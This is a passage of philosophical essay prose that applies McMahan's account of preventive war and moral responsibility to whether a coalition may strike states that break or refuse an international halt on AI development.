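McMahan's *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent* gives the most useful account for this case. He argues that all defence is preventive, since nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. For him, the key question is whether the people attacked are morally responsible for an unjust threat. An enemy who has planned to kill you while you are paralysed is responsible, even though the attack is a week away. A five-year-old whose genes make him almost certain to become a serial killer isn't, because he has done nothing yet. McMahan thinks locking the boy up might still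 be permissible, but that it would wrong him and society would owe him compensation.

A party that secretly breaks the halt is more like an enemy. McMahan allows preventive force when the target has already committed an offence that could be a just cause for war and makes a later attack more likely. His example is Iraq in 2003, if it had kept the weapons that the ceasefire banned. A party that broke the halt would also have created the danger by breaking its word, though it wouldn't be planning to attack anyone.

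A state that never signed and thinks its project is safe is less responsible than the enemy but more responsible than the boy. Unlike the boy, it has chosen to do something that may kill other people, but it doesn't plan to hurt them. How responsible it is depends on how reasonable its belief is. If it has published its safety tests and invited outsiders to check them, it bears little blame even if it turns out to be wrong. If it refuses to look at the evidence, it bears much more. The guards and technicians in the building may bear almost no blame in either case.

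McMahan thinks a strong case can be made for Israel's raid on Osirak, but he relies partly on the belief that it killed nobody, when in fact it killed eleven people. He also gives weight to Iraq's hostility towards Israel, and the sincere holdout has no such hostility.

His main objection to preventive war is that governments almost never have good enough evidence of what another state will do. He imagines an "intentionometer" that reads intentions without error, and says it would completely change the morality of prevention. Used on a state that refuses to halt AI development, the device would only confirm that the state means no harm. The coalition would need evidence about how the AI will behave, which nobody can yet predict reliably.

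McMahan's reasoning could still permit a strike if the evidence were strong and nothing gentler would work, just as it might permit locking up the boy. The coalition would then be wronging some people to protect others, and would owe compensation to those it wronged and to the families of anyone it killed.
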